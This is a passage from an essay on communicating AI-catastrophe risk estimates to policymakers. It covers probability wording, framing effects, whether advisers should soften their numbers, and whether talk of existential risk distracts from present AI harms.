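Burnham's advisers wrote that AI "could" outrun human control, and officials can read a word like that very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance, while a State Department official had assumed it was much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

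Numbers avoid that confusion, but some people worry that giving numbers makes guesses look scientific and encourages rash decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more interested in gathering more information. This is encouraging for advisers who want to give numbers. With AI, though, officials may disagree about whether the risky action is building it or stopping it, and they may not have time to gather more information.

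Politicians are also sensitive to wording. People often choose differently when the same results are described as lives saved instead of lives lost. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel on decision problems and found that this framing strongly affected how they weighed risks. The politicians were also more likely than other people to stick with a policy when told it was the status quo.

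An adviser who reports a 60% chance of losing control of AI should therefore add that this leaves a 40% chance of keeping it. Attachment to the status quo may matter more. If she describes today's laws as normal and a treaty as a departure from them, she may tilt the minister toward doing nothing. She could instead present leaving the law alone as one of the three choices.

None of these experiments was about AI or extinction, and hypothetical choices don't put anybody's career at risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit it is unclear whether ideas about AI reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

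### Should forecasters soften a number?

An adviser who believes the risk of losing control of AI is 60% may be tempted to tell the minister 20%. Most of the minister's other contacts might say 5%, and she might stop inviting an adviser who sounds like a crank. An adviser nobody listens to can't prevent anything, and a 20% risk already seems bad enough to justify strong measures.

But the size of the number can affect which measures look worthwhile. Suppose a safety program would remove a tenth of whatever the risk is, and the minister will fund it only if it cuts the risk by at least three percentage points. If the risk is 60%, the program cuts it by six points and she should fund it. If the adviser tells her 20%, the adviser keeps access to the minister, but she rejects the program because it seems to cut the risk by only two points.

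Understating risk estimates also makes them less reliable for everyone else who uses them, as exaggerating them does. A minister who averages five advisers' estimates can allow for honest disagreement, but can't correct the average if each adviser has lowered theirs by a different, undisclosed amount.

Some forecasters are instead tempted to sound more alarming in public than in their research. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* observes this tendency among climate scientists when they speak to the popular media. Officials may see both the papers and the media statements and wonder which the scientists believe.

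An adviser can be tactful without changing her estimate of the risk. She can begin with the policy she recommends, explain how unsure she is, and mention that many experts give lower estimates. If she thinks the risk is between 30% and 80%, she should say so. Saying "more than 10%" is less helpful because it could mean 11% or 60%, which might call for different policies.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

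Some critics think that even an honest forecast of catastrophe does harm, because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing. In the week after the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Her examples of these harms include data centers and the use of AI in war. She found the timing suspicious, because executives began talking about the end of the world just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also thinks the same people are likely to profit from investment in both AI and AI safety.

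Lennard's argument could hold even if the executives sincerely fear extinction, because talking about it could still be convenient for a company that would rather discuss the 2030s than this year's electricity bills. But she needs evidence that this talk distracts people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

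That is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliament may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and company lobbyists can push for the one they prefer. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed the insiders' warnings.

Public bodies can work on both kinds of danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that Britain's AI Security Institute studies bias and misuse as well as catastrophic risks. Burnham also addressed both. He told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and his government promised tougher security rules for hospitals and for energy and water companies. But cyberattacks also feature in many stories about AI takeover,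 so they were unlikely to lose policymakers' attention to catastrophic risks. That competition might do more harm to workers whom an algorithm treats unfairly, or to towns that don't want a data center.

Researchers could find out by comparing the hours legislators spent on each problem, and the money they gave it, before and after September 2026. Some measures wouldn't force legislators to choose between the problems. If companies had to report serious incidents and let independent experts inspect their systems, regulators could learn about biased hiring tools as well as escaped agents, provided the rules covered both.
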